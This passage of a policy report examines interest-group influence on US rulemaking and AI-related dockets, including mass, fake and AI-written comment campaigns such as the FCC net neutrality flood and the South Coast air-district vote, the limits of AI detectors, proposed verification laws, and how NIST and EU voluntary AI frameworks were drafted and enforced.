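The comparison can also miss influence. A company that persuades the agency while staff are still drafting has no reason to ask for changes later, so the proposed and final texts match and the comparison shows no effect. Wagner, Barnes and Peters argue that interest groups are badly unbalanced at these obscure stages and that the imbalance affects the rules. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) followed 125 rules at EPA, OSHA and the Federal Communications Commission from the early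 1980s to 2009, and found much influential participation both before and after the comment period. They warn against generalising from any one of the three agencies, because each dealt with outsiders so differently, and that warning applies to Fan and Yao, who studied only EPA.

Even when a rule really does match a group's wishes, that does not establish capture, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued, because the group may have had the better case. A request will also fully match the result if the agency already intended to do what the comment asked. This is one reason not to read too much into the finding in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* that 19% of mass-campaign requests fully matched EPA's changes.

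Researchers can narrow these gaps by measuring an outcome more closely tied to the comment. In *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, Costa, Desmarais and Hird examined whether the research EPA cited in its economic analysis of a major rule changed after people commented. If a study first appears in the analysis after a commenter submitted it, the comment is much more likely to be the cause, though EPA might still have found the study on its own.

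### How too much information becomes power

The law professor Wendy Wagner has a different explanation of how industry wins, one that needs no friendly officials. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) she describes *information capture*, in which a party gains control over a rule by supplying far more information than it needs to make its point. It works roughly like this:

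1. The law obliges the agency to consider everything people send, but sets no limit on how much they send. Court rulings reward groups that include too much over those that include too little.
2. The record grows, and so does the cost of reading it. The sender pays none of that cost.
3. Groups with little money drop out, some of them halfway through. They can't afford the experts, and a dispute over technical minutiae is hard to explain to donors.
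4. The agency now faces one well-informed side that can credibly threaten to sue, and no opponent is left to test its facts.
5. Staff resist some of the demands but probably give way on others, especially when a deadline is close.

Wagner calls this lack of limits "filter failure". Courts, by contrast, cap the length of briefs and exclude evidence that would waste time. In older accounts of capture, companies win officials over with contributions or the prospect of a job. Information capture can happen even when the officials are honest and the companies never set out to overwhelm the agency.

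Some evidence fits Wagner's account. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests filed enormous comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits, while individuals mostly sent general letters with little new information. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) coded 300 comments on 30 rules from six financial regulators. Most comments only supplied information, and few threatened to go to court or Congress, but Wagner's theory doesn't need an explicit threat, since agency staff know which companies can afford to sue.

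### Evidence in the AI dockets

Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in AI policy. They collected 40 federal dockets from 10 agencies, including proposed rules and requests for information, and kept only those that had led to a government response. They extracted the sources cited in each of 2,664 comments and compared the types of commenter. The ratios in this table are relative to a business comment of the same length.

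| Type of commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 |

In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources and universities cited nearly ten. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited more law and government material than did the firms they often represent, which may reflect a division of labour.

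Self-citation was common among all types of organisation. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own work, but just 38 made more than half of all the self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Of the research papers that universities cited, 40.3% were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. The paper's discussion states that businesses refer to their own research most often, which contradicts these figures. Businesses' self-citations did go more often to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed (64.1%, compared with 38.5% for universities). But that is only 75 of 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as something to study further.

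Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 of the 13,698 comments from their sample because they were shorter than two pages. Individuals had written 8,327 of those, and most of the rest were form comments. The individuals in the table are therefore unusual in writing at length, and a typical member of the public probably cites even less. The exclusion probably matters little for the comparison between businesses and universities. But an illustrator who writes one paragraph about losing clients to an image generator has also given the agency evidence, and counting citations misses it.

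Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments *alone* are a means of information capture. Their data undercut a simple version of the idea, in which companies overwhelm regulators with studies, but they are a weaker test of Wagner's version.

The first is the control for length. Wagner is concerned about volume, and holding length constant removes it from the comparison. Comments twice as long had about 2.4 times as many citations, so a company that writes twice as much as a university could supply the same number of sources and take up twice as much staff time. Tran and colleagues also excluded spreadsheets, appended reports and every attachment after the first. That makes sense for a study of citations, but a company trying to overwhelm an agency would largely use such material.

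Citations are also a poor measure of how much technical information a comment contains. A cloud company that describes how its agents failed last month may cite nothing, yet nobody else can supply that information. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, both of which a company can provide without citing anything.

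Finally, comments are only one of the channels Wagner lists, along with phone calls, meetings, follow-up memos and petitions after the rule is final. Part of her mechanism is also missing from the requests for information, because the agency has no duty to answer comments and has made no rule that anyone could sue over. Companies that behaved as Wagner describes in an EPA rulemaking might well send an AI docket only a short letter and a few links.

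### From binding rules to voluntary guidance

Most of this research concerns comments on proposed rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center also noted this in its study of how agencies ask the public about rules already in force, which it called one of the few systematic analyses of that kind of consultation. Applying the findings to NIST's voluntary work on agents therefore involves some guesswork.

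The legal incentives are much weaker for NIST guidance. With no rule to defend in court, NIST has less reason to cite comments it will ignore, and companies have less reason to pack the record. If NIST credits a comment, the credit may therefore mean more than a citation in one of Love's rules. But small organisations also lose some protection. A consumer group can make an agency defend a binding rule in court, but if it objects to a NIST guideline, it can usually only write again.

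The advantages of money and knowledge carry over to standards for AI agents, because someone still has to read long technical drafts and the companies that run agents at scale still hold most of the records of what went wrong. Contact before the first draft probably matters at least as much, because NIST develops guidance partly through meetings and joint projects with those companies. Firms also help write the text in standards committees, which is a different kind of influence from commenting.

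Measuring who succeeded would be harder. A request for information comes before any draft, so researchers have no earlier text to compare with the outcome. Once NIST publishes draft and final guidelines on agents, researchers could repeat Fan and Yao's comparison. They would first have to adapt the software, which finds obligations by looking for words such as "must" and "shall", because voluntary guidance mostly uses "should".

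Fan and Yao suggest that agencies report their responses to comments provision by provision, instead of only summarising the main issues. NIST could do this for its agent guidance by publishing a table of each change and the comments it credits for that change. Readers would still have to trust NIST's stated reasons, but they could check whether those comments asked for the change.

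## What happens when comments arrive in floods?

Anyone can comment on an open docket, and software has made commenting almost effortless. A few people could read the 930 or so comments on NIST's agent request. But the IRS, the US tax agency, received almost 45,000 on a single proposal, and the telecoms regulator received more than 20 million on another. A flood can bury the useful comments and lead officials to mistake a large number of messages for a large number of people.

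### Three kinds of comment

In 2021 Steve Balla and six other scholars reported on the problem to a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. Their study, the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), separates three things that people often confuse:

- *Mass comments* arrive in far greater numbers than the agency usually gets. Often an organisation has run a mass comment campaign, asking many people to send the same text or nearly the same text.
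- *Computer-generated comments* are the work of software instead of a person.
- *Falsely attributed comments* carry the name of someone who did not send them.

Mass comments, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed comments overlap, but each can occur alone. If 10,000 members of a hiking club send in the club's letter under their own names, those are mass comments, and nothing about them is improper. If a retired engineer has a chatbot write up her objections, the comment is computer-generated, but the opinion and the name are hers. A letter forged in a neighbour's name is falsely attributed even if the forger typed every word.

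The legal questions differ too. False attribution may be a crime, and it harms the person whose name appears. Computer-generated comments raise the question of whether a program counts as one of the "interested persons" whom the Administrative Procedure Act allows to comment. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) notes that the 2021 definition predates routine public access to AI. The scholars had in mind software that both wrote the comment and dealt with the agency, so the definition is a poor fit for the engineer, who reads her letter and sends it herself.

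### The FCC's net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. Almost 22 million comments arrived by the deadline and another three million afterwards, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022). Only about 6% were unique. On nine occasions more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second.

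New York Attorney General Letitia James published an investigation in May 2021. She concluded that about 18 million of the comments, or 81%, were fake, as The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported. The fake comments came from both sides of the debate.

Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments to the FCC, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The work went to "lead generators", companies that collect and sell people's contact details. They were supposed to offer prizes such as gift cards to people who agreed to send a comment. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes one chain of contractors, in which the coalition hired a political consultancy, which hired another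 company, which hired a small advertising firm in California.

That firm, which BuzzFeed News identified as LCX Digital, claimed that more than 1.5 million people had agreed to have comments sent in their names, but none had. It copied about 1.4 million of the names from breached data that someone had posted online in 2016, and took most of the others from an earlier FCC campaign. The Attorney General found that the organisers had ignored warning signs, but she found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud.

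Three other companies, responsible for about 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. In a second round, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient paid a total of $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023). LCX and Lead ID had each made up responses for 1.5 million consumers, and Ifficient had supplied more than 840,000, The Independent reported. The second-round penalties came to about 16 cents a comment, while the campaign had paid roughly 50 cents for each fake. A penalty that small, six years later, is unlikely to deter the next contractor by itself.

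A further 9.3 million fake comments opposed the repeal of net neutrality. About 7.7 million of them came from a 19-year-old college student who used software to make up names, according to a summary of the findings by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. The student did not steal anyone's identity.

If the FCC had treated comments as votes, the fake comments on each side would nearly have cancelled out, leaving about 800,000 more for keeping the rules. The FCC repealed them anyway, so the number of comments probably did not decide the outcome. The agency's replies also suggest this, because they took the unusual step of citing individual comments by number. A researcher who traced these citations recovered about 1,200 matches between comments and responses, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). The fakes mainly harmed the people whose names the contractors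 used and anyone who hoped to learn public opinion from the docket.

### The South Coast vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its staff proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, and sales targets for electric ones. Staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. On 6 June the board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

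More than 20,000 emails opposing the proposal arrived before the vote, while the agency's agenda items normally draw a handful. In early 2026 the Los Angeles Times obtained public records showing that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the investigation. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent of the Southern California Gas Company. He did not answer questions about who paid.

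The district's staff wrote to 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had sent the comments. Five replied. Two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. A sample of five is compatible with a true rate of false comments anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The people who replied may also be unrepresentative, since someone who discovers a comment sent in their name has more reason to write back than someone who remembers sending it. The check establishes only that at least three of the 172 comments were false and at least two were genuine.

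Staff also found an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, though a platform that sends letters for willing users might produce that pattern too.

CiviClick did not respond to the Los Angeles Times before publication. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied that the company had used AI in this campaign but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He had told a trade magazine that the company contacted more than half a million people to get its 20,000 messages. Environmental groups asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote.

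Whether the named people agreed to the emails matters more than whether AI wrote them, although most coverage of the case concentrates on the AI question. If all 20,000 had agreed, this was an ordinary mass comment campaign with better software. It was a fraud like the one at the FCC if most had not, even if a person wrote every email.

Nobody can say whether the emails changed the result. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", though his claim should be discounted a little because he was promoting a successful campaign. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and about 250 people joined the board meeting, many of them worried about the cost. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would go to court over any penalties on gas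 appliances. Still, the vote would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides. The board has elected and appointed members, and a politician who normally gets five letters has more reason to notice 20,000 than an FCC lawyer building a legal record.

Fewer comments may be enough to influence regulators elsewhere. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software firm that uses AI sent at least 85 letters opposing a San Francisco Bay Area rule to phase out gas water heaters. A business group, the Bay Area Council, had paid the firm. Regulators noted the opposition, and staff recommended a year's delay. Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but the Council did not answer questions about what the money was for, so the payment does not show that Chevron paid for the letters.

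### How common floods are, and whether they work

Scholars writing for the Administrative Conference concluded in 2022 that these comments were not a crisis. They knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules or to rulemaking as a whole. They had interviewed staff at several agencies, including EPA and the FCC, in 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Their conclusion is therefore a good guide to form letters but a much weaker one to comments written with AI.

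Floods of comments to the federal government are concentrated in a few agencies and proposed rules. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and 30.6 million of them went to the FCC. GAO picked ten proposed tax regulations at random and found that five had drawn 11 comments or fewer, while one had drawn 11,050.

GAO also looked at two larger IRS dockets. A 2023 proposal on digital asset transactions drew 44,821 comments, and some commenters reported that they had used AI to write them. Others complained that people were "spamming" the agency with AI text, which would make their own concerns harder to hear. A proposal on a clean hydrogen tax credit drew 29,989 comments after interest groups gave their members templates. Officials told GAO that the IRS had enough staff at the time to avoid substantial delays to either rule. GAO still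 thinks the agency risks being unprepared for the next flood. The IRS has no policy on mass or AI-written comments, and in January 2026 officials said they had no way to identify the AI-written ones. GAO recommended that the IRS write a policy, but the Treasury refused, saying its existing guidelines were flexible by design.

There is little evidence that mass comment campaigns change federal rules, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's match rate for EPA does not settle the question. No comparable study covers local boards, where the South Coast case suggests that the number of comments may matter more.

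Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* gives the most direct measurement of AI text in a federal docket. Staff ran all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings, one on telephone networks and one on satellites, through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It classed 131 of them (91%) as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, and found traces of AI in the other 11. The institute discloses that an AI model wrote the post. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which still mostly wrote their own filings. A paid campaign would have little reason to flood these dockets, so the scan is poor evidence about disputes that might attract one, such as a fight over gas heaters.

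One of the partly flagged filings, from the Brazilian satellite operator Embratel, shows how hard "AI-written" is to define. Pangram scored it in 17 overlapping pieces. The first seven, covering matters such as foreign ownership and bonds, scored 4% or less. Seven of the later ones, on more routine subjects such as reporting, scored above 50%. A lawyer probably drafted the company's main arguments and used AI for the rest, so neither "AI-written" nor "human-written" would describe the filing accurately.

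### Why detectors mislead

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments and runs a detector that catches 95% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. These rates are invented, and they describe a good detector. How much the agency can trust a flag depends heavily on what share of the comments are machine-written.

| | If 10% are machine-written | If 1% are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
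| Machine-written comments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Human comments | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 198 |
| Total flagged | 1,130 | 293 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 16% | 68% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. When machine-written comments are rare, though, even a small error rate among the many human ones produces more false flags than true ones. If *p* is the share of machine-written comments, *s* the share of those the detector catches and *f* the share of human comments it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are wrong is

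*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *s p*].

With these error rates, most flags are wrong whenever fewer than about 2% of the comments are machine-written.

The same arithmetic applies to the FCC scan, in which Pangram classed two of 144 comments as fully AI-written. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human text would flag about three of those comments even if people had written them all. Pangram may well make far fewer mistakes than that, but the scan alone doesn't establish that anyone filed a fully AI-written comment. At a 2% error rate, an agency that deleted flagged comments from a docket as large as the IRS's on digital assets could discard comments from up to 900 real people.

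Even a correct flag is of little use, because it does not show whether the comment is accurate or whether the named sender agreed to it. A flag also would not reduce the reading for IRS officials, who told GAO that they must consider every unique comment, whether or not AI generated it.

### Removing duplicates

The least controversial response is to use software that groups identical and nearly identical comments. Suppose an agency receives 300,000 comments and the software finds 30,000 distinct texts among them. At five minutes each, reading every comment would take 25,000 hours, while reading one copy of each text would take 2,500 hours, a little more than one person's working year.

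Spangher and colleagues grouped the comments in their dataset with a standard technique called MinHash. Such programs break each comment into short overlapping strings of words, reduce the strings to a small numerical fingerprint, and group comments whose fingerprints mostly match. Letters that differ only in the signature or an added sentence end up together. Agencies mostly want this, but someone who adds a paragraph about her own farm to a template has supplied new evidence, so staff need to see the additions as well as the template.

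AI can defeat the method because, as IRS officials observed, it writes a different comment for each person even when they all make the same point. If a campaign had a chatbot reword its letter for every member, the agency could again have close to 300,000 distinct texts. The software would then have to group comments by argument instead of wording, which takes more judgement and is easier to get wrong.

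Agencies also use the simple tools less than one might expect. The IRS has de-duplication software that it bought for lawsuits, but had used it on only about five proposed regulations. Officials said that loading the comments and setting up accounts takes time, so reading by hand is sometimes quicker.

### Checking who sent it

The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal and a test to check that every sender is human. The test would probably have stopped the student in the FCC case, whose software generated the names. It would have done less against the industry campaign, because the contractors held real people's details and could have paid workers to complete the test, though each comment would have cost more.

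A confirmation email checks consent more directly. But about a third of the FCC comments came from temporary or disposable email domains, and whoever sets up such an address can also answer the confirmation email. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes planning experts who suggest asking for a ZIP code. This asks little of commenters and would show whether they live nearby, but a stolen contact list could easily include ZIP codes.

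An agency could instead ask the campaign's organisers for proof that people agreed, but that proof can be fabricated. In the LCX case, New York's investigators found that the firm had fabricated all or nearly all of its consent records in at least three other advocacy campaigns. Consent records are weak evidence when the only party keeping them is paid for each name.

Checks also discourage real people from commenting. The Sierra Club's Dylan Plummer, who campaigned for the South Coast rules, worries that AI comments will make all comments less credible, and that the safeguards will then deter people from taking part. Regulations.gov currently accepts anonymous comments, which matters to someone who wants to report a hazard at her own workplace. An agency could keep that option, verify only the commenters who give a name, and use the anonymous comments for information without counting them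 as a measure of support.

California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 in February 2026. The bill would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback and would clarify that "member of the public" does not include AI systems or autonomous agents. This is easy to apply to a bot acting alone, but much harder to apply to an agent whose owner told it to object to every new road in her district. She is a member of the public and she authorized the comment, so the agency would have to decide whether the bill excludes only the agent's words or her opinion as well.

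### Labels and H.R. 9643

Congress has considered a federal version, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), or H.R. 9643, from Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican. It would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment, and to identify mass comments and label them publicly. The Office of Management and Budget would write guidance within 240 days, and each agency would publish a policy on mass and computer-generated comments.

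The bill as introduced let an agency post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies, much as the Administrative Conference had recommended. The substitute that the committee chairman, James Comer, offered in July drops that option (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643*, 2026). Each copy an agency posted would then carry its own label, which would make every signer visible in the record but would not shorten it.

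The committee approved the bill on 22 July 2026, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). The vote was 24 to 19, and all the Republicans who voted supported the bill while all the Democrats who voted opposed it, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed that vote as the bill's latest step. Higgins said he had already changed the wording to meet Democrats' concerns.

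The bill would do less about AI than its supporters suggest. A person who pastes in a chatbot's letter would pass the human check, while a platform that sends letters for people who agreed to them might fail it. Agencies would have to label mass comments but would only need a policy on computer-generated ones. That may be wise because the flags can be unreliable, but the labels would then apply to the hiking club's comments and miss those of a forger who varies his text. The bill also covers only comments on proposed rules, so it would not apply to NIST's request for information on agents.

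Advocates of public participation have a wider objection. While the Administrative Conference was drafting its recommendations in 2021, several groups argued in a statement published by Free Press that agencies must not treat comments from the public at large like fraudulent ones. They feared that the draft would still cast mass comments as disruptive. H.R. 9643 partly addresses this concern, because it describes mass comments as a vital part of the process and does not change how agencies consider them. A label could still affect how a busy official reads a comment.

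### Agencies that read comments with AI

At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The IRS has no such tool for tax regulations. Its lawyers told GAO in February 2026 that they would first need to assess whether AI analysis meets the requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act.

Agencies must answer significant comments as part of what lawyers call *reasoned decision-making*. An agency does not have to weigh arguments by how many people make them, so it can safely treat 50,000 copies of a letter as one argument. But if software sets aside the one comment showing that the agency's cost estimate is wrong, the rule is vulnerable in court, no matter how accurately the software sorted the rest. IRS officials told GAO that their legal obligations stay the same however many comments arrive.

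An agency can test its software by reading a random sample of what the software set aside. Suppose the program marks 3,000 of 30,000 distinct texts as substantive and sets aside 27,000, and staff read 300 of those at random and find nothing significant. With 95% confidence, the true rate of significant comments in the pile is then below about 1%, which still allows for up to about 270 missed comments. Reading 3,000 and finding nothing would lower that limit to about 27. Sampling takes little work and is worth doing, but it can't show that the software missed nothing.

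Spangher and colleagues built software that extracts individual claims from comments and links them to the agency's responses, which is close to what an agency would need. On the FCC docket it recovered 88% of the links that an earlier researcher had established from the FCC's own citations. Some of the links it missed were to passing references, so its real performance is probably a bit better. But one stage of the matching worked very poorly for six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, where few confirmed examples were available to learn from. Accuracy at one agency is therefore weak evidence of accuracy at another.

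The benchmark that accompanies the dataset tests whether AI models can write useful feedback on a proposed rule themselves. Only 18% to 30% of what the models wrote matched points that human commenters had made. The models tended to criticise proposals in general terms, without the citations and first-hand experience that people brought. Most models also leaned towards the government's position, agreeing with up to 68% of government commenters' claims and as few as 26% of those from labour unions. A low match does not prove that the feedback was bad, since a model could make a good point that no human made. But an agency would be unwise to ask a model what the public thinks instead of opening a docket.

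These results give an agency good reason to check its sorting tool separately on comments from unions, companies and individuals, because a tool could have high average accuracy and still do badly on one group. They do not show that a model would misfile a union's letter, since sorting comments is easier than inventing them.

NIST's more basic problem is getting usable text out of the comments. Spangher and colleagues managed this for about 71% of all the comments they collected but only 43% of NIST's, partly because their software could not read some PDF files. NIST has the original files and could do better. But a tool that missed attachments, as Fan and Yao's often did, would keep the short notes and lose much of the evidence NIST had asked for.

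## How are voluntary frameworks written, and when do they bind?

Voluntary frameworks take shape through workshops as well as written comments. NIST wrote its Cybersecurity Framework, which became a model for its later work, largely by presenting drafts at workshops. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots) came out of similar rounds of drafting. All three were voluntary when they appeared, but legislatures and regulators have since attached consequences to them.

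### From first call to final text

The main dates come from NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1*, NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

| | Cybersecurity Framework | AI RMF | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | President Obama | Congress | EU AI Act |
| First call for input | 26 February 2013 | 29 July 2021 | 30 July 2024 |
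| Drafts | July, August and October 2013 | March and August 2022, after a concept paper in December 2021 | November and December 2024, March 2025 |
| Final text | 12 February 2014 | 26 January 2023 | 10 July 2025 |
| Time taken | Just under 12 months | 18 months | Just under 12 months |
| Who held the pen | NIST staff | NIST staff | 13 independent experts |

Obama's Executive Order 13636 gave NIST a year to write a framework for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and hospitals. NIST sent out a request for information two weeks later and used the 270 or so answers to plan a three-day workshop at Carnegie Mellon University in May. It then repeatedly published a draft, debated it with participants for two or three days, and revised it. The July draft was little more than an annotated outline, but by late August it was a full document. At the September workshop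 in Dallas, participants wanted the framework's core expressed as outcomes, and NIST wrote it that way.

The pace favoured people who could drop their other work. Participants had nine days to read the July draft before the next workshop and two weeks to read the August one. NIST's webcasts of the workshops helped, but it did not hold its special sessions for small and medium businesses until November, after it had put the last draft out for formal comment.

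NIST reports more than 3,000 workshop attendees and 15,000 comments. The two written rounds brought in only about 500 submissions, so the 15,000 probably counts individual remarks. The 3,000 may count people once for each workshop they attended. NIST says the last workshop and comment round "heavily influenced" version 1.0. The text changed a lot between drafts, but NIST's account doesn't show whose requests it adopted.

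The AI RMF took 50% longer. Congress ordered it in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021, according to the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST published a concept paper first, so people could object to the general approach before a full draft existed. On the day of release, NIST said it had received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. That averages fewer than two per organisation, so most of them probably didn't comment on every version.

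The EU's process was larger and worked differently. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants on 30 September 2024 and split the work among four groups, according to the European Commission. If everyone joined one group, each had about 250 members. A group that size can comment on a text but can hardly write one, so the 13 experts drafted it. They published three drafts (dates in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025) and finished more than two months late (Agence Europe, *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*). The final text came out about three weeks before the legal duties it explains took effect.

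Companies also had a stronger reason to engage with the EU's experts than with NIST. The AI Act had already created duties that would apply regardless of what was in the Code, so the debate in Brussels was about how to meet them. NIST had to write something that companies would choose to use.

### What a framework contains

The Cybersecurity Framework has a *core* of outcomes, which NIST groups under broad *functions*. Version 1.0 had five: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function divides into categories and subcategories, and each subcategory describes a result without prescribing a method. One subcategory, for example, is that an organisation manages access permissions on the principle of least privilege, so that nobody has more access than their work requires. NIST lists *informative references* beside each outcome to existing standards that contain the technical detail.

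A company then draws up a *profile* of the outcomes it achieves now and those it aims for. It also picks one of four *tiers* to describe how thorough its risk management is. NIST sets no minimum tier or passing score.

The AI RMF has a similar design, with four functions. *Govern* covers who is responsible, *map* covers what a system does and whom it could affect, *measure* covers testing, and *manage* covers acting on the results. NIST also publishes a playbook of suggested actions, which it can update without reopening the framework. NIST writes profiles in the other sense too, the kind Amazon and CSET wanted for agents, and published one for generative AI in 2024.

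This looseness is why the documents last. NIST wrote the outcome on access permissions years before anyone let a chatbot make payments, yet it applies to AI agents unchanged. NIST only has to add new references. Detailed rules go out of date much faster. For example, many organisations used to make staff change their passwords every few months, but NIST advised against this in 2017.

The same wording makes compliance hard to verify. Suppose a company lets its email agent read, send and delete messages, and argues that the agent needs all three powers to tidy an inbox. An auditor thinks a person should approve every deletion. Both accept the principle of least privilege, but the framework gives them no way to settle the disagreement. A fixed rule, such as "the agent may not delete anything without approval", would settle it, but would be wrong for an agent whose job is to delete spam.

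The EU Code is closer to a list of duties, but it has the same problem in places. Its Commitment 8 covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, the Act's term for the most serious large-scale harms. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code came out, the European Commission was still working out how to interpret that commitment in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The paper examines the commitment's wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of the text, compares practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a checklist.

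One part of the commitment is to define four kinds of responsibility, which an inspector could check on an organisation chart. Another is to promote a "healthy risk culture", which is much harder to inspect. Leaving out the detail made the Code easier to agree on, but somebody eventually has to write a checklist that supplies it. The people who do may have more influence over what companies do than most of the thousand who joined the drafting.

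### Who uses them, and whether they help

Most of the evidence on uptake comes from surveys and estimates. Gartner, a research firm, estimated that 30% of US organisations used the Cybersecurity Framework in 2015 and expected 50% to use it by 2020. Such figures don't show whether a company rebuilt its security around the framework or consulted it once. Nobody has to register to use either of NIST's frameworks, so there is no list to check survey answers against. In August 2014, six months after the framework's release, NIST asked users about their experience and called the framework a "living" document that their feedback would shape (NIST 2014). Responding was voluntary, and those who did probably liked the framework more than those who had ignored it.

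Measuring whether the framework improves security is harder still. Comparing breaches at similar companies that did and didn't adopt it could mislead in either direction. Careful companies are more likely to adopt a framework and would probably suffer fewer breaches even without it, which would make the framework look better than it is. But if adopters monitor their systems better, they will also discover breaches that others miss, which would make it look worse.

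The US government has not collected much of the data such a test would need. GAO reported in February 2020 that most of the agencies overseeing critical infrastructure sectors had no way to determine how widely firms used the framework. They had not collected sector-wide information on improvements either, although Obama's order had asked for guidance on measuring performance. The main evidence for the framework is therefore its popularity and the judgement of security professionals, both of which are weaker evidence than a measured fall in breaches.

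The EU Code at least has a public list of signatories. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. A signature is better evidence than a survey answer because a regulator can hold the company to it. But it is still a promise, and the companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House had on average disclosed only about half of what Wang and colleagues looked for.

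### How much soft law has any enforcement

In the broadest review of AI soft-law programmes, Gutierrez and Marchant found public mechanisms for enforcement or implementation in only about 30% of them. They coded each programme, all dating from 2001 to 2019, on up to 107 variables and themes, according to their *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings.

Outsiders could probably enforce even fewer than 30% of the programmes, because the review counted internal mechanisms, such as staff training, a committee or a "champion" for the issue, as well as external ones such as third-party verification. But some programmes may have had working mechanisms that were never publicised.

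The sample also consists mostly of loose documents. *Soft law 2.0*, another summary of the review, reports that 79% of the 634 programmes were principles, recommendations or strategies, while only 60 were standards and 16 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes. The cut-off at the end of 2019 excludes the AI RMF and the EU Code. The review is therefore good evidence about the AI ethics principles of the late 2010s, but weaker evidence about detailed frameworks. Governments started about a third of the programmes, so weak enforcement was not limited to industry codes.

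Programmes work better when participants have a reason to comply. Video game publishers, for example, created their own age-rating system to keep the government from intervening. The Carnegie Council article adds that people must also see a programme as legitimate. Governments, courts, insurers and business partners have provided the reasons to comply with voluntary security and AI standards.

### Orders to agencies and purchasing rules

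A government can start by making a voluntary framework binding on its own agencies. NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework under Executive Order 13636, which left companies free to ignore it. In May 2017 President Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which required every federal agency head to use the framework to manage the agency's cybersecurity risk. The framework stayed voluntary for private companies. NIST had expected others to adopt it, describing version 1.0 as a structure that "organizations, regulators and customers" could use.

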